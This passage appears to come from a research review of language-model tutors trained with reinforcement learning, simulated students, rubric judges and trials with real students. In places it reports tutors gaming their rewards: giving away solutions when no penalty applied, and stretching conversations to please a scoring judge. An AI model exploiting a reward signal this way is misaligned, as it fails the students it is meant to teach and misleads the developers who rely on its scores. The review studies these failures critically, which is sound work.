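| Tutor | Average rank (1 is best) | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 2.12 | 7.36 |
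| GPT-4o | 2.13 | 8.07 |
| DPO policy | 1.75 | 8.55 |

The policy's lead was statistically significant, but the annotators hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.06 for the rankings and 0.15 for the rubric scores. These results can both be true if each annotator favoured the policy overall but on different turns. LLMKT's rankings correlated with theirs about as weakly (0.08 on average). This gives little reason to trust LLMKT's prediction for any particular turn, and labelling a pair relies on that prediction.

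### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) use online reinforcement learning to train a family of tutors called EDUARDO. The title refers to a problem in education research, which is how to give a student enough help to avoid getting stuck without having the tutor do the work. They test the student on a set problem after the conversation, so the tutor can't gain by asking easier questions.

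An earlier system, TutorRL, tested the student on the problem they had just discussed, with the conversation still visible. The tutor could do well simply by stating the answer. Macina and colleagues set three conditions to make teaching pay better than telling:

1. **Transfer:** The test uses a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story.
2. **Student's notes only:** The test hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only its own side of the conversation.
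3. **A cost for telling:** The tutor receives a penalty if a judge finds that it said something false or handed over the solution.

For example, if a tutor discussed 1/2 + 1/3, the test might ask for 1/4 + 2/5. The tutor's explanation of sixths would disappear, but the student's own line "a half is three sixths" would remain.

The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no instruction to act confused, so its mistakes are real ones. It attempts the new problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. If its success rate rises from $p_{\text{pre}}$ to $p_{\text{post}}$, the learning gain is

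$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

Going from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 gives a gain of $(0.625 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5$, or half of the possible improvement. If the success rate falls, the gain is the new rate minus the old one. The reward also shrinks when the tutor writes or reasons at great length.

Macina and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time from their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last column, a separate model trained to assess teaching compares the tutor's turn with a human teacher's.

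| Training | Simulated gain | Conversations that hand over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The simulated gain is almost the same in every row. Without a penalty for telling, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student did about as well on the test. Hiding the tutor's words removes the reward for telling but doesn't make telling harmful, because the student can copy the solution into its own notes. Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward alone doesn't favor teaching over telling. The penalty for telling does, but it amounts to two absence criteria applied by a judge, so the method still relies partly on a small rubric.

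They ran each version once, and the 13% is unreliable because many of that tutor's conversations were cut short. They also warn against using the simulated gain to rank tutors. Two older models that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14, presumably because the student benefits from its own attempts.

The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, raised the gain from 0.22 to 0.29 and gave away the solution as rarely as before (9%). It asked students to justify something more often (up from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves), explained less (down from 18.5% to 3.9%), and stopped setting independent work.

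This isn't good evidence that tutors should explain less. The test erases the tutor's words, so an explanation helps only if the student writes part of it down. People, by contrast, remember some of what they read. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each conversation covered only one. Both changes reflect what the test could measure. Adak and colleagues place TutorRL at E3, and EDUARDO belongs there too because its learning gains are simulated.

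A developer could label fixed pairs in a similar way, by testing a student model on a new problem after showing it each explanation. This would take many attempts per explanation. If the success rate is near 50%, the difference between two rates measured with 16 attempts each has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With 400 attempts each, it would be about 3.5 points.

### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

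These methods depend on simulated students reacting to teaching as real people would. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built simulators of 60 real people from their records: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained a model on many people's records in each subject, then adapted it to each person.

The table compares the fidelity and responsiveness of the simulators with those of GPT-5.4, which had a description of each person in its prompt. Fidelity is how well the simulator's answers match the person's own, including the wrong ones. Responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after reading guidance about a mistake.

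| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

Asking a strong model to play a particular student is clearly a poor substitute in chess. In mathematics, the trained simulators were only slightly more faithful. They chose the same one of four options as the student 64% of the time.

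More seriously, the responsiveness score compares the simulator's answer with the correct answer rather than with what the student did next. Real students often read a hint and still get the question wrong. A simulator that reproduced this would score lower than one that always learned from guidance, which would get a perfect score. If the mathematics simulators correct themselves 92% of the time, poor explanations can't produce much worse results than good ones.

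Yang and colleagues reply that a simulator has to respond to guidance, or it can't show a tutor whether the guidance helped. That is true, but the simulator also has to fail when a real student would. Adak and colleagues say a simulated learner has interventional fidelity if it changes as a real one would after different kinds of teaching. The chess and mathematics data can't test this, because a language model wrote the guidance after the records were made, so the people in them never saw it.

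Simulating how a student talks is easier than simulating how a student learns. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed experts a real student's reply next to one from their simulator, and the experts picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is little evidence of whether the simulator learns at a realistic rate or from the same explanations as a real student.

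Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor. Eight competitive players rated its advice and that of two other tutors, one without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The new tutor's advice was free of misleading errors 90.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% and 71.6% for the other two. Its guidance averaged 3.31 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.99 and 3.08.

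Yang and colleagues credit the simulator, but their reward also included scores for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked. The board-description score could easily account for the drop in errors. The players judged the advice rather than learning chess from it, so this is E2 evidence.

### What teachers preferred

PEARL is also the name of the tutor that Chang and colleagues trained using their simulated students. During training, a judge scored each whole conversation on eight qualities, such as accuracy, not giving the answer away too early, and prompting the student to reflect. Two experienced teachers then compared PEARL's conversations with those of other tutors, without knowing which was which. The table counts a tie as half a win. The last column gives the training judge's average score for each of the other tutors; PEARL scored 92.9.

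| Other tutor | Teachers preferred PEARL | Training judge's score for the other tutor |
|---|---|---|
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | 83.3% | 51.9 |
| MuduoLLM-14B | 79.5% | 59.2 |
| PEARL's base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.5% | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.9% | 91.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.2% | 93.9 |

The teachers agreed with the judge about the large differences, including the improvement over the base model. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, even though the judge scored GPT-5.1 slightly lower. In a separate check on 300 pairs of conversations, the judge picked the same conversation as the teachers 94.3% of the time when the conversations differed widely in quality, and 69.3% of the time when they were close. The lower agreement on close pairs is another reason to drop near-ties when using such a judge to label preference pairs.

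The judge's scores also rose while reinforcement learning stretched the average conversation from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. A real student might well have given up before the sixteenth round. Chang and colleagues then added a penalty for length, which brought the average back to 6.9 rounds without lowering the average score.

The comparison with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric, because PEARL was also trained on conversations that a stronger model wrote. The teachers judged how well PEARL taught a simulated student, so their judgments are again E2 evidence. Chang and colleagues leave testing whether real students learn more to future work.

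### Trials with real students

Gains on a rubric can disappear when real students use the system. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) worked with a Dutch tutoring company to train a system that picks one of 20 teaching prompts to suit the subject and topic. The system changes only the tutor's instructions. A language model scored each conversation on 14 yes-or-no criteria, which the researchers weighted by how closely each one tracked human-labelled learning outcomes.

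With simulated students, the new system scored 0.694 and the company's usual prompt scored 0.647. The researchers then randomly assigned 359 high-school students to one or the other and analysed 656 conversations.

| Measure | Usual prompt | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, simulated students | 0.647 | 0.694 |
| Rubric score, real students | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| Real students who went on to practice exercises | 19.6% | 19.1% |

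The last figure is for the system's normal mode, in which it always picks the prompt it rates highest. When it chose with some randomness, 28.1% of conversations led to practice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among longer conversations, the new system needed about three fewer turns. This reduction was not significant across all conversations, and the prompt may affect which conversations become long.

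Conversations that were followed by practice had higher rubric scores (0.599 against 0.560). This doesn't show that meeting the criteria encouraged students to practise, because a motivated student can raise the score and then do the exercises anyway. In the simulations, conversations with motivated students averaged 0.733 and those with unmotivated students 0.544, a gap four times as large as the new system's advantage over the usual prompt.

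Comparing each student's own conversations removes part of this problem. Students got 76% of exercises right after their higher-scoring conversations and 70% after their lower-scoring ones. With only 56 cases, the difference could easily be chance, but a useful effect can't be ruled out either. The study measures what real students did next but doesn't include a controlled test of what they learned, so it fits best at E3. That puts it on the same level of the ladder as EDUARDO, although behaviour from real students deserves more weight.

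Ten of the studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed measured human learning. Several found that tutors built on language models helped when the support was well structured or adapted to the student. The results also depended on whether students used the tutor. In one school experiment, long-term access to Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, did not automatically lead to much real tutoring. The one study at E5 found that success during practice and lasting learning don't always go together.

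None of this directly tests training on preference pairs. Of the 15 studies in the review that trained a tutor in some way, only one measured human learning. It used reinforcement learning to choose high-school students' next practice problems. After five months, those students did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. The training improved the choice of problems, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to explain better.

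The review also includes Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor that kept students more engaged than reading did, though they did not learn significantly more in the short term. This is a reason not to treat a favorable reaction as a sign of understanding. However, engagement isn't quite the same as liking an explanation, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods taught equally well.

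An experiment could measure both how helpful students find explanations and how much they learn from them. Each student would read an explanation from one of two policies, chosen at random, and rate how helpful it was. They would then put it away and solve a new problem, such as 1/4 + 2/5, and try another a week later. If the policy trained with a rubric earned higher ratings but its students gave no more correct answers, the training would have made the explanations more appealing without helping students learn more.

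An experiment that measures whether students understand more needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers to one problem, a researcher would need about 390 students in each group. Detecting a 60% preference for one policy's explanations takes about 200 comparisons, and one person can make dozens of them.
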